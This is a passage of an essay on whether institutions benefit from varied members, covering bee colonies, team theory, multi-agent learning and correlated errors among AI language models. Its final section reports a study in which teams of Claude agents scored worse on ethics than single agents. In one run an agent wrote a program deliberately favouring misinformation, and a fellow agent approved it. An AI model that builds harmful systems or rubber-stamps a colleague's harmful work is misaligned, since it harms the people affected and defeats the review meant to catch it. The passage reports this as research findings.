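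So the team studies are evidence against mixing careful and careless people in one small group. They provide little evidence about whether an institution should have different kinds of people in different roles, and none about groups whose members rarely meet, such as buyers and sellers in a market.

Supervisors' ratings also leave out some benefits that defenders of variety have in mind. An employee who refuses to falsify accounts could lower her team's rating and save the company. Such events are rare, so a study that follows teams for a few months will usually miss them. We can also learn little about extreme personalities from these studies, since employers have already turned away many unsuitable applicants.

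A better test would compare whole institutions that differ only in how varied their members are. Researchers can set up bee colonies this way, though not courts or parliaments.

### Bees with different thresholds

A honeybee queen mates with many males, so the workers in a normal colony come from a dozen or more fathers. Researchers can create a more uniform colony by inseminating a queen with sperm from a single male.

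Julia Jones and colleagues used this method in *Honey Bee Nest Thermoregulation* (2004). Young bees develop properly only if the nest stays close to 35°C, and workers cool it by fanning their wings. The temperature was more stable in colonies with several fathers than in colonies with one. Workers with different fathers also tended to start fanning at different temperatures, which may explain the greater stability.

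Suppose a nest warms by 1 degree every ten minutes, and each bee that fans for those ten minutes cools it by 0.04 degrees. Two hives each have 100 bees that might fan. In one hive, every bee starts fanning above 35°C. In the other, the bees' thresholds are spread evenly between 33°C and 37°C, so the average is also 35°C.

| Minutes | Temperature, same threshold | Temperature, mixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
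| 0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| 10 | 32.5 | 34 |
| 20 | 33.5 | 34 |
| 30 | 34.5 | 34 |
| 40 | 35.5 | 34 |

In the first hive, all 100 bees fan at once, cool the nest by 4 degrees, and then all stop until the nest is too hot again. In the second, about 62 bees fan at first. As the nest cools, all but 25 stop, and those 25 exactly offset the warming.

Variation is useful here because each bee's reaction is all-or-nothing, and when they react at different points, the colony's response is gradual. In the soldiers' case, the hope was that one refusal to obey an order would set off others, whereas the bees need to avoid all reacting at once.

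Identical bees could get nearly the same result if each were more likely to fan as the temperature rose. In the example, each bee would have a 25% chance of fanning at 34°C and about a 62% chance at 35.5°C. The temperature would wobble a little because the number of fanning bees would vary by chance. So the hive needs its bees to respond at different times, and lasting differences between them are one way to do this.

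Heather Mattila and Thomas Seeley tested a broader range of benefits in *Genetic Diversity in Honey Bee Colonies Enhances Productivity and Fitness* (2007). They compared colonies whose workers had 15 fathers with colonies whose workers had one. The diverse colonies established themselves faster, collected and stored more food, grew larger, produced more males and were more likely to survive the winter.

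This is probably the best experimental evidence that a complex group can benefit from variety among its members. Because the researchers set the number of fathers, a colony's success can't have caused its diversity. As a group, the colonies with one father should also have had roughly the same average traits as the colonies with 15.

But genes affect more than dispositions. In another experiment, Seeley and David Tarpy (2007) infected colonies with a bacterial disease and found that those with many fathers coped better. Some of the advantage in growth could therefore come from varied immunity, which has no obvious equivalent in a parliament. Worker bees also have little to gain from competing with each other, so the experiments provide no evidence that conflicting aims help a group.

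### The retracted spider studies

For several years, studies of spiders seemed to provide evidence closer to human personality. Some spiders live in colonies, and individuals differ in boldness, which researchers measured by how long a spider took to move again after a puff of air. The behavioural ecologist Jonathan Pruitt published many papers on how a mixture of temperaments affected these colonies.

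In early 2020, journals retracted three of the papers after a co-author, Kate Laskowski, and others found blocks of repeated values in data that Pruitt had supplied. Many spiders had supposedly taken exactly the same time to move, to a hundredth of a second. The papers were:

- *Individual and Group Performance Suffers from Social Niche Disruption* (2016), which reported that groups did worse if researchers kept changing their membership.
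- *Evidence of Social Niche Construction* (2014), which reported that spiders developed stronger individual personalities the longer they lived with the same companions.
- *Persistent Social Interactions Beget More Pronounced Personalities in a Desert-Dwelling Social Spider* (2014), which reported a similar effect in another species.

Journals later retracted more of his work, and McMaster University, his employer at the time, concluded that he had fabricated and falsified data. It seems best to give no weight to findings about mixed colonies based on data he collected, even in papers that haven't been retracted. The retractions remove some of the most quoted evidence that mixed colonies do well, but they don't show that mixed colonies do badly.

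### Who wants a government job?

People are not assigned to institutions as bees are to hives. They choose where to apply, and the choice can depend on their character.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked 669 university students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them according to the total they reported. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but a very high total was suspicious. Students who reported high totals were more likely to want a government job. The researchers also gave the task to government nurses, and those who reported high totals were more likely to miss work without a valid reason, so the game seemed to measure something relevant to behavior at work.

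Denmark shows the opposite pattern. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Sebastian Barfort and colleagues used a similar dice task and found that more honest students were more likely to want public sector work. The dishonest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. The researchers concluded that raising public salaries would attract more dishonest candidates.

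An official has much the same role in both countries, but the job attracts different people. Where officials can take bribes or skip work unpunished, a dishonest person has more to gain from becoming one. Where they can't, the same person may do better in business. (The studies measured what students wanted, though, and governments don't hire everyone who applies.)

Neither study shows that a society benefits from having both honest and dishonest people. If dishonesty is common, it helps when honest people take the jobs where the public most needs to trust them, as they seem to in Denmark. But the Danish government would be no worse off if the students bound for private firms became equally honest.

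### Do institutions make people different?

An institution may attract people whose character suits the work, or the work may change their character. Adam Smith thought work had changed the porter and the philosopher in this way.

In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), a study of German men by Joshua Jackson and colleagues, those who were less agreeable at school were more likely to choose the military over civilian service. After training, the recruits were also less agreeable than a comparison group, and the difference was still there five years later. So the army partly selected and partly produced the temperament we associate with soldiers. The study doesn't show that this temperament made them better at the job.

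In *Niche Diversity Can Explain Cross-Cultural Differences in Personality Structure* (2019), Paul Smaldino and colleagues proposed the niche diversity hypothesis, which applies this idea to whole societies. A "niche" is a way of making a living or gaining a place in society. They argue that people's traits tend to come in a few standard combinations in a society with few niches, while having more niches lets people succeed with, and therefore develop, more unusual combinations.

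Suppose we score everyone from 1 to 10 for sociability and diligence. A village has two niches. Half the people are leaders, who score 9 for both, and half are followers, who score 1 for both. You can therefore infer how diligent a villager is from how sociable he is. A town adds niches for sociable people who aren't diligent, such as entertainers, and diligent people who aren't sociable, such as bookkeepers. If a quarter of the population is in each niche, the correlation between the two traits falls from 1 to 0.

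But the spread of each trait is the same in both places, because half the people still score 9 and half still score 1. In Harrison and Klein's terms, the town has more variety (kinds of people) but no more separation (spread in sociability or diligence).

The hypothesis began as a way to explain results like those of Michael Gurven and colleagues (2013). They studied the Tsimane, foragers and small-scale farmers in Bolivia, and did not find the usual five personality traits. The Tsimane's answers instead fitted two broad groups of characteristics, one covering sociability and helpfulness and the other industriousness. A later comparison of 55 countries found that traits were less closely linked in more complex societies. Smaldino and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a computer model in which people adapt to niches.

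*Niche Diversity Predicts Personality Structure Across 115 Nations* (Durkee and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with data from about 685,000 people. Countries with more niches again had weaker links between traits, which supports the hypothesis about combinations of traits. But the number of niches was not consistently related to how widely people varied on each trait, which counts against the simpler claim that complex societies have a wider range of greed, caution or ambition.

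The questionnaires may not measure the same thing everywhere. Rachid Laajaj and colleagues (2019) found that standard personality questions often failed to measure the intended traits in face-to-face surveys in low- and middle-income countries. Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, which can make unrelated traits look connected. Durkee and colleagues still found the main pattern after using statistical methods to make the answers more comparable, so bad measurement is unlikely to explain all of it.

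A harder objection is that countries with many specialised jobs are also richer, more urban and better educated. Any of these differences could weaken the correlations between traits, and people with more varied personalities might also create new kinds of work. Comparing countries at one point in time can't separate these explanations. Following people as new industries arrive in their region would be more informative, especially if the study also tracked who moved in and out.

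Jobs can shape people only to a limited extent. Twin studies attribute roughly 40% of the differences in personality within a population to genetic differences, and the rest includes measurement error and many influences unrelated to work. So a city that started again with identical babies would probably regain only some of its present variety.

### If institutions create the variety they use

Institutions could depend on varied people in the short run even if they create all the variety themselves. For example, a hospital that trains its own surgeons still can't perform surgery without them.

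But then a society could start with similar people, as long as they can become different when their work calls for it. A drug that made everyone a little kinder would do less lasting harm to variety than Gyngell and Easteal fear if people still adapted to their roles afterwards. It would be more dangerous if it also fixed their temperaments for life.

Finding that surgeons are bold or that prosecutors are severe therefore doesn't show that an institution needs a supply of such people. To show that for surgery, we would have to find that timid people remain worse surgeons even after they have had time to adapt.

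## Can a group with a single goal do without varied members?

People who start out alike can still end up in different jobs as they adapt to their work. The economic theory of teams goes further by assuming that members also share a single objective, so they never disagree about which outcome is best. They can still fail, because each knows different things and may not know what the others will do.

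### One goal, different information

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, chose to study teams because they are a particularly simple kind of organisation. He and another economist, Roy Radner, developed the theory in a 1972 book. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, describes the general problem:

1. Several agents each have certain decisions to make.
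2. The best decisions depend on facts that nobody knows at first, though everyone knows how likely the possibilities are.
3. Each agent then learns some of the facts.
4. Before that happens, the team chooses a rule for each agent, which fixes what the agent will do given what it learns. The aim is to find the set of rules with the best average result.

In Arrow's example, each manager controls one resource and knows only how much of it there is. Suppose one manager has flour, another has butter, and a pastry takes one unit of each. A pastry is worth 1, but either manager can instead sell their ingredient for 0.2 a unit. Each stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, regardless of the other.

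If the managers knew both stocks, each would send the bakery an amount equal to the smaller stock and sell the rest. Arrow proved that without this knowledge, each should send everything up to a fixed ceiling. Raising the ceiling slightly above *y* produces another pastry only if both stocks are larger than *y*, which has probability *(1 − y/100)²*. It also costs 0.2 in lost sales for each stock larger than *y*, or *0.4(1 − y/100)* on average. The best ceiling is 60, where these two amounts are equal.

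Both managers follow the same rule but act differently. If there are 90 units of flour and 30 of butter, the flour manager sends the bakery 60 units and sells 30, while the butter manager sends all 30. The bakery makes 30 pastries and wastes 30 units of flour.

This rule yields 34.4 on average, compared with 33.3 if both managers always send everything and 40 if they tell each other what they have. So talking is worthwhile if it costs less than 5.6. Arrow also considers cheaper arrangements, in which managers send rough signals to a central office, which adjusts the ceiling.

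The managers have no reason to lie about their stocks, because both want to maximize the same total. Real employees may care more about their own pay. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) asked whether an employer could get such people to behave like a team. Paying people only when they make the right decision would work, but the employer would have to know which decision was right. Profit-sharing requires less information, but a careless employee then costs everybody money.

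Groves found pay rules that lead the managers of a company's separate divisions to report accurately and decide well, without the head office needing extra information. His proof assumes that divisions affect each other only through the head office and that managers don't collude. Under those conditions, a group can act as if it had a single goal even though its members are selfish.

Sharing a goal doesn't make it easy for a group to find the best rules for making decisions. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that simple rules are best in one special case, but Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard. No known method for solving such problems stays fast as they get larger.

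### When does it pay to act differently?

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, studied teams whose members divide their effort between tasks and all receive the same reward. They asked when a team does better if its members divide their effort differently from one another.

Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to split between two tasks, and the team earns the value of its weaker task. If a task is worth the larger of the two efforts spent on it, identical agents can do no better than to put half a unit into each task, which earns 0.5. Two specialists earn 1. If the efforts on a task add up instead, both teams earn 1. Other rules give other results:

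| What a task is worth | Identical agents, half a unit on each task | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The larger effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| The sum of the squared efforts | 0.5 | 1 |
| The sum of the efforts | 1 | 1 |
| The sum of the square roots of the efforts | 1.41 | 1 |
| The smaller effort | 0.5 | 0 |

The first rule suits a search, where a second person looking in the same place adds nothing. The last rule suits a job such as carrying a piano, where everyone has to lift at once.

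Amir and colleagues write the team's reward as

*R = U(T(a₁), …, T(a_M))*

Here *a_j* is the list of the agents' efforts on task *j*, *T* turns that list into a score for the task, and *U* combines the scores of all *M* tasks. The "heterogeneity gain" is the best reward the team can get when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can get when they must all divide it the same way. The gain is never negative, because agents who may differ can still act alike.

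Whether there is a gain depends on how *T* and *U* respond to inequality. One list is more unequal than another with the same total if we can turn the first into the second by moving effort from larger entries to smaller ones. A function is Schur-convex if making the list more unequal never lowers its value, and Schur-concave if doing so never raises it. It is strictly Schur-convex if more inequality always raises the value, as it does for the sum of squares.

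Amir and colleagues proved three main results:

- Suppose *T* is strictly Schur-convex and the team's reward rises whenever any task's score does. Then acting differently is better, unless every best plan for identical agents puts all of them full-time on one task.
- If *T* is Schur-concave, acting differently brings no gain.
- If the task scores always have the same total and *U* is strictly Schur-convex, there is again no gain, because the team does best by putting everyone on one task.

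The proof of the first result starts with the best plan for identical agents and keeps the total effort on each task the same, but concentrates it in fewer agents. This raises the tasks' scores and therefore the team's reward. The second proof instead spreads each task's total effort evenly over all the agents. This never lowers the task's score, so for any varied plan there is a uniform one at least as good.

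The example in which the larger effort counts is an extreme case that the first result doesn't strictly cover, so Amir and colleagues calculated it separately. With *M* tasks and at least as many agents, specialists gain *(M − 1)/M*, which is 0.5 for two tasks and 0.9 for ten.

The need for varied members also depends on whether agents can split their effort between tasks. If each agent must choose one task, identical agents all choose the same one and earn nothing from the other, even when their efforts add up. For example, if two kitchens each need a cook and neither cook can work in both, the cooks have to go to different kitchens.

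Amir and colleagues then trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In some teams, all the agents shared one neural network, while in others each agent had its own. In the two-agent, two-task game from the first row of the table, the gain from separate networks was 0.504, almost exactly the predicted 0.5. With four agents and four tasks, it was 0.69, a little below the predicted 0.75.

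The predictions were also useful in games with movement. When two agents had to cover two goals, those with a shared network tended to head for the midpoint between them, while those with separate networks went to one goal each. Teams with separate networks also did much better in a game of tag that rewarded the chasers only if they caught both runners. But when everyone needed to go to the same goal, teams with separate networks did slightly worse because they took longer to learn to act alike.

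The theory covers only how a team earns its reward. A narrow corridor that forces robots to take turns might also make different behaviour useful, but Amir and colleagues do not settle such cases. Still, their results show that a shared goal can require team members to behave very differently.

### How identical agents come to act differently

Agents can act differently without having separate networks or different characters. When Amir and colleagues let agents with a shared network sense their teammates, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensors' range increased. Each agent could see which goal its teammate was heading for and choose the other one.

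Agents that can't see each other can use labels to divide the work. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If the taxi with the lower number plate always serves the group going home and the other taxi serves the group going to work, the team earns 2 every time.

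Labels can work less well when agents have to learn how to use them. A common method trains one network for all the agents and gives it each agent's label along with what that agent observes. *HyperMARL* (2024) reports that this worsens interference between agents, so that what the network learns from one agent can disrupt what it has learned from another. To reduce the interference, the paper proposes a second network that uses the labels to produce separate settings for each agent.

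Choosing at random doesn't require labels, but it can be wasteful. If each taxi tosses a coin, they serve different groups half the time and earn 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can raise this average alone, because the other's coin is equally likely to match whatever it does, but they can raise it together. If one goes to work 60% of the time and the other 40%, the average rises to 1.52. It reaches 2 when one always goes to work and the other never does.

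Emmons and colleagues proved a general version of the first point. If interchangeable agents share a payoff and all follow the same plan, and no small change made by all of them would raise that payoff, then no agent can raise it by changing its own behaviour alone. So a team that learns a single plan for everyone may settle on a mediocre one that no member can improve alone.

Random choice can be much worse in larger groups. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. If each robot chooses *b* with probability 10% and *c* otherwise, exactly one chooses *b* only 39% of the time. Identical robots do better choosing *a* unless the harder plan earns more than about 2.6 times as much.

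If the taxis can try again, randomness can produce a convention. They toss coins each morning until they serve different groups, then keep those roles. The chance that they still clash after five mornings is about 3%. But a convention may fail with strangers. If taxis in one town learn that the lower number goes home, and those in another learn the opposite, a pair with one taxi from each town could clash every day.

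### When coordination fails

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested copies of several AI language models on the "dining philosophers" problem from computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. This deadlock hurts everyone, so it is a failure of coordination rather than a conflict of interest.

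When the agents acted at the same time and couldn't communicate, copies of GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that chose at random did so in only 13%. (There were 20 or 30 runs per model, too few to show that GPT-5.2 was really worse than chance.)

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the arrangements around Gemini 2.5 Flash while keeping the model the same:

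| Arrangement | Runs that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| No messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% |
| Agents sometimes wait a turn or two at random | 0% |

One round of messages may fail because agents who all announce the same plan have no chance to agree on who will switch. Each result of 0% comes from only 20 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%. But it seems clear that labels, randomness or enough discussion can greatly reduce the problem without adding a different kind of agent.

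Taking turns also helped, though not for every model. When the agents acted one after another, Gemini 2.5 Flash never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs, mainly because its copies kept waiting. This has a similar cause to everyone grabbing a fork at once, since no member of a group of identical agents is naturally inclined to go first.

### Which arguments survive a shared goal?

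We can now revisit the earlier arguments, supposing that everyone has the *right* objective and gives no special weight to their own comfort, pay or power.

| Argument for differences | Problem it addresses | Does it survive a shared, correct objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival ambitions in government | Officials want power | No |
| Paid advocates and biased officials | People won't work carefully without a personal reason | No |
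| A central banker stricter than the public | A bank can't commit to low inflation | No, if wage-setters share the objective too |
| Scientists who compete for a prize | Everyone wants to use the best method personally | No, because altruistic scientists can divide the methods between them |
| Harsh people who punish cheats | Some people exploit others | No |
| Different talents and tastes | No one suits every job | Yes |
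| Different methods and opinions | Copies share blind spots | Yes |
| Different local knowledge or habits | Communication is costly | Yes, though people may not need different characters |
| Conflicting objectives | The shared objective may be wrong | Only if we drop the assumption that it is right |
| Independent people who can refuse | One party may capture the group | Only if someone can change or override the objective |
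| Variety for its own sake | Uniformity may be bad in itself | Yes, if variety really has such value |

The central banker is the least obvious case, because even one who shares society's objective is tempted to surprise wage-setters. But if the wage-setters shared that objective too, they would agree to wages that produced the right level of employment, and the banker would gain nothing from a surprise. More generally, Marschak and Radner pointed out that if a team has found its best set of rules, no member can improve the result by breaking a rule alone, so the team doesn't need outside commitments to keep its members in line.

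People can share an objective and still have different tastes, and the best way to meet the objective can depend on those differences. Ana and Ben could both want the greatest total enjoyment and still give Ana the apples because she likes them more. Night owls and heavy sleepers could likewise agree about who should work at night.

**Shared blind spots.** Suppose each reader of a safety report misses a fifth of its errors. Three readers whose mistakes are independent will all miss the same error less than 1% of the time, but three copies of one reader may all miss the same 20%. Being unselfish doesn't help a reader see what she always overlooks. The remedy is to use different information, training or methods, and people with the same goal would want to do this. (How far different AI models make the same mistakes is a matter for measurement.)

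Communication takes time and effort, but that isn't always a reason to have varied members, since Arrow's managers coped by following a common rule. Lasting differences in temperament can still make discussion unnecessary. If everyone knows that Ruth is bold and Tom is cautious, both will expect Ruth to go first when there is no time to discuss it. A rota could also settle who goes first, but only in situations that someone had foreseen.

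**Mistakes in the objective.** Suppose a hospital's managers forget to include patients' recovery in its target, so everyone there wants only to shorten waiting times. The staff may coordinate well and still send patients home too early. A nurse with a different aim might object, but conflicting aims are an unreliable way to fix such mistakes. In Michelini and Osorio's simulation, communities with varied standards did no better than uniform ones when only one standard was correct.

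The hospital needs someone who can notice that the target is wrong, and colleagues who will listen. Staff with a single goal could do this if they all wanted patients to recover and treated the target as an imperfect measure of recovery. Noticing the mistake is harder if it is in their deepest aims, because then nobody in the hospital has a reason to object. This is the strongest case for keeping some people with different objectives, but it is still a second-best argument, and it depends on those people having enough influence to be heard but not enough to block everything.

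A shared goal also gives anyone who wants to misuse the group a single thing to exploit. Suppose a corrupt minister needs ten officials to approve an illegal payment, and each has a 90% chance of giving in. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is about 35%. If they are copies who respond to the same threat or argument in the same way, it is 90%. Requiring ten signatures therefore gives little protection unless the signatories can reach different conclusions. They needn't want different things, but it helps if what persuades or frightens one doesn't work on all the others.

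Some people think variety is good in itself, so a world with many kinds of character is better than an equally happy and prosperous world in which everyone is the same. If they are right, a correct objective would include variety, just as the members of a botanical garden might all want it to contain many species. This would be a reason to have varied people, whether or not the variety is useful. But it wouldn't be a reason for them to have conflicting objectives, since they could all agree that variety is worth keeping.

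## What happens when similar AI systems fill many roles?

In the replacement test, copies of one person fill every post in an institution. With AI systems, this can actually happen. A company can have one copy of a language model write a report, a second copy check it and a third approve it, and thousands of companies can use the same model for similar decisions. Researchers call a group of AI systems a monoculture when they are so alike that they make mistakes together.

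Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* showed that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate for each member. Suppose three employers each have a recruiter who recognises a good applicant 70% of the time, independently of the others. At least one of them will recognise her 97% of the time. If all three switch to the same program, which recognises 80% of good applicants, each employer does better, but all three miss the same 20%.

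### How much is another copy worth?

Suppose 100 surveyors estimate the cost of repairing a bridge, and each is typically wrong by £10,000. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only £1,000, because most of the errors cancel out. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the surveyors share.

Let *r* be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If all the judges are equally accurate, averaging *n* of them is as good as averaging this many independent judges:

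*1/(r + (1 − r)/n)*

The term *(1 − r)/n* comes from errors that each judge makes separately, and it shrinks as the group grows. The *r* comes from shared errors and doesn't shrink, so a group of any size is no more accurate than *1/r* independent judges.

| Number of judges | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 | Worth if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
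| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 surveyors are worth about two, and their average is still typically wrong by about £7,100.

The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, but yes-or-no verdicts have a similar problem. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each judge is right 80% of the time. If three independent judges all say it is true, the chance that they are right is over 98%. If the three are copies that always answer alike, that chance is still 80%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that a shared failure can look just like successful corroboration, and recommends treating unanimous agreement about an ambiguous case as a possible warning sign.

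### Shared errors and shared aims

Copies of a model usually have the same blind spots, and they may also have the same objective, but these are separate problems. Suppose one copy argues that a contract is safe to sign and another argues that it isn't. Their objectives conflict, but if the model tends to overlook tax clauses, neither copy will mention them.

Conversely, if every reviewer mainly wants the deal to go through, they may all spot a bad tax clause and say nothing. Reviewers who were more perceptive or had different blind spots wouldn't help. So before adding variety to a group of AI systems, we need to know whether the danger is that they will all miss a problem or that none will object to it.

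### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined models' answers on multiple-choice tests. When two models both get a question wrong, comparing their answers reveals a problem only if the answers differ. On a test that 71 models took, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On a test with more options and 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

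Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. An organization that replaces its checking model with a more accurate one might therefore get a less independent check.

These percentages are agreement rates, so we can't use them as *r* in the formula. The same study also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. With that value of *r*, the 20 models would be worth about one and a half independent judges.

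That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The researchers defined a model's error as the gap between its rating and a human's, so an odd human rating counts as an error that every model shares. If the human ratings were as unreliable as the models' ratings, even independent models would appear to have errors with a correlation of 0.5.

Shared mistakes also distort results when one model judges another's work, because the judge accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

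In a simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. This doesn't show that the models were wrong, because 20 perfect judges would all choose the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%.

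A more general difficulty is deciding how much agreement to expect from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that the answer depends on assumptions the researcher must choose. Suppose a test is half easy questions, which two models always get right, and half hard ones, which each gets right half the time. Both models score 75%. Given only these scores, we would expect independent models to be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of questions. But if the two models' results on the hard questions are independent, they will match on 75% of the whole test, because they find the same questions easy.

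When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong answer, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But this correction can hide a real monoculture, because a question may look hard only because every model in the study has the same weakness. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated. The similarity appeared once they added models from other companies to the analysis.

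A second model does little to catch mistakes when it fails on the same questions as the first, whatever the cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, though. If a question is simply hard, another model of similar ability will probably fail too, whereas a person or a differently built program might do better if the models share a blind spot.

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt, the text that tells a model what to do. The models gave similar results, but few people would have been rejected by all of them. This looks more reassuring than the 20% in the hiring simulation, perhaps partly because each simulated firm had to turn away three-quarters of its applicants.

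### Similar answers to open questions

Many questions have no single right answer, so researchers measure how similar the models' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered 100 open-ended questions 50 times. A program then scored how close each pair of answers was in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

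A model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores mean little without a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same question share a topic and often a format, so they may score highly even if their ideas differ. In their data, between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, which suggests that some of the similarity is real. But neither study asked people the same questions, so we can't say how unusual the models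 are.

The critics also reexamined the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, about 80% mentioned a river, while the alternatives included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. The answers are still very repetitive, but this may be easier to fix than if the models produced only two metaphors, because a better prompt could bring out the rarer ones they already produce.

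A narrow range of answers can also be an advantage. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared models' output with the available training data. Models could produce only positive reviews of books that had divided human readers, which hides useful information. But they also wrote efficient code more often, and few programmers would give up efficiency for variety.

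### Matching is easier than differing

Whether similarity helps depends on the task, as we would expect from the curvature result for teams. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 301 people and 16 language models. Each answered 12 questions such as "name a city". Some only had to give a valid answer, some could earn a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and the rest could earn one for giving a different answer. The people could win a dollar, while the models were told only that there was a reward.

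The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer:

| Instructions | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models adjusted their answers to the reward, so their similarity wasn't just a fixed habit. But they were much better than people at giving matching answers and much worse at giving different ones. When they had to differ, their written reasoning was mostly about finding an obscure answer, such as a little-known city. This is a sensible plan with a stranger, but a copy of the same model is likely to think of the same answer.

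Individual models varied widely around these averages. When copies of Gemma 3 were supposed to differ, they gave the same answer 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11% of the time. Models that wrote out their reasoning step by step were better at giving different answers. The experiment used models available in November 2025, so newer ones may have improved.

### Accurate individuals, uniform groups

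People sometimes try to create a varied group of AI agents by telling each to represent a different country. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics like religion, politics and family. The study covered 18 models and 19 national cultures. In the main experiment, five agents running on the same model answered 223 questions as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand.

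The researchers measured two things. "Alignment" was how closely each agent matched the most common answers in its country, and "diversity" was how far apart the agents' answers were. One might expect a group of accurate agents to be about as diverse as the countries they represent, but a small example shows why this needn't happen. Suppose two countries' typical answers to a question are 30 and 70 on a scale of 100:

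| | First country | Second country | Error per agent | Distance between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 30 | 70 | – | 40 |
| First pair of agents | 40 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Second pair of agents | 20 | 80 | 10 | 60 |

Both pairs of agents are equally accurate, but one pair is three times as diverse as the other. Only perfect accuracy would guarantee the right amount of diversity. Across the 18 models, the correlation between alignment and diversity was −0.12, and the margin of error was wide enough to include a moderate relationship in either direction.

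All the groups were less diverse than the real countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most diverse model scored 36 and the countries' answers scored 44. Some of the models' diversity could be random variation in their answers, so the real gap may be larger.

The human figure also has problems, because Xu and colleagues reduced each country to its most common answers. This leaves out disagreement within countries such as Brazil or Nigeria, and it can exaggerate differences between countries. If 51% of people say yes in one country and 49% in another, the method treats the two countries as opposites.

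### Teams of copies at work

Similar answers matter most when AI agents are supposed to check each other. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude models. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents advised businesses on problems like raising a bank's profits. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

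Each task set a business goal against an ethical limit. For example, treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them, so the software could save money by missing cases of sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, ethics meant following principles Anthropic had published. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

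Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the problem. An agent that wrote the whole proposal considered who might be harmed, while an agent that only prepared the financial forecasts often didn't. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a program that deliberately favoured misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it, even though it had designed a more balanced program itself.

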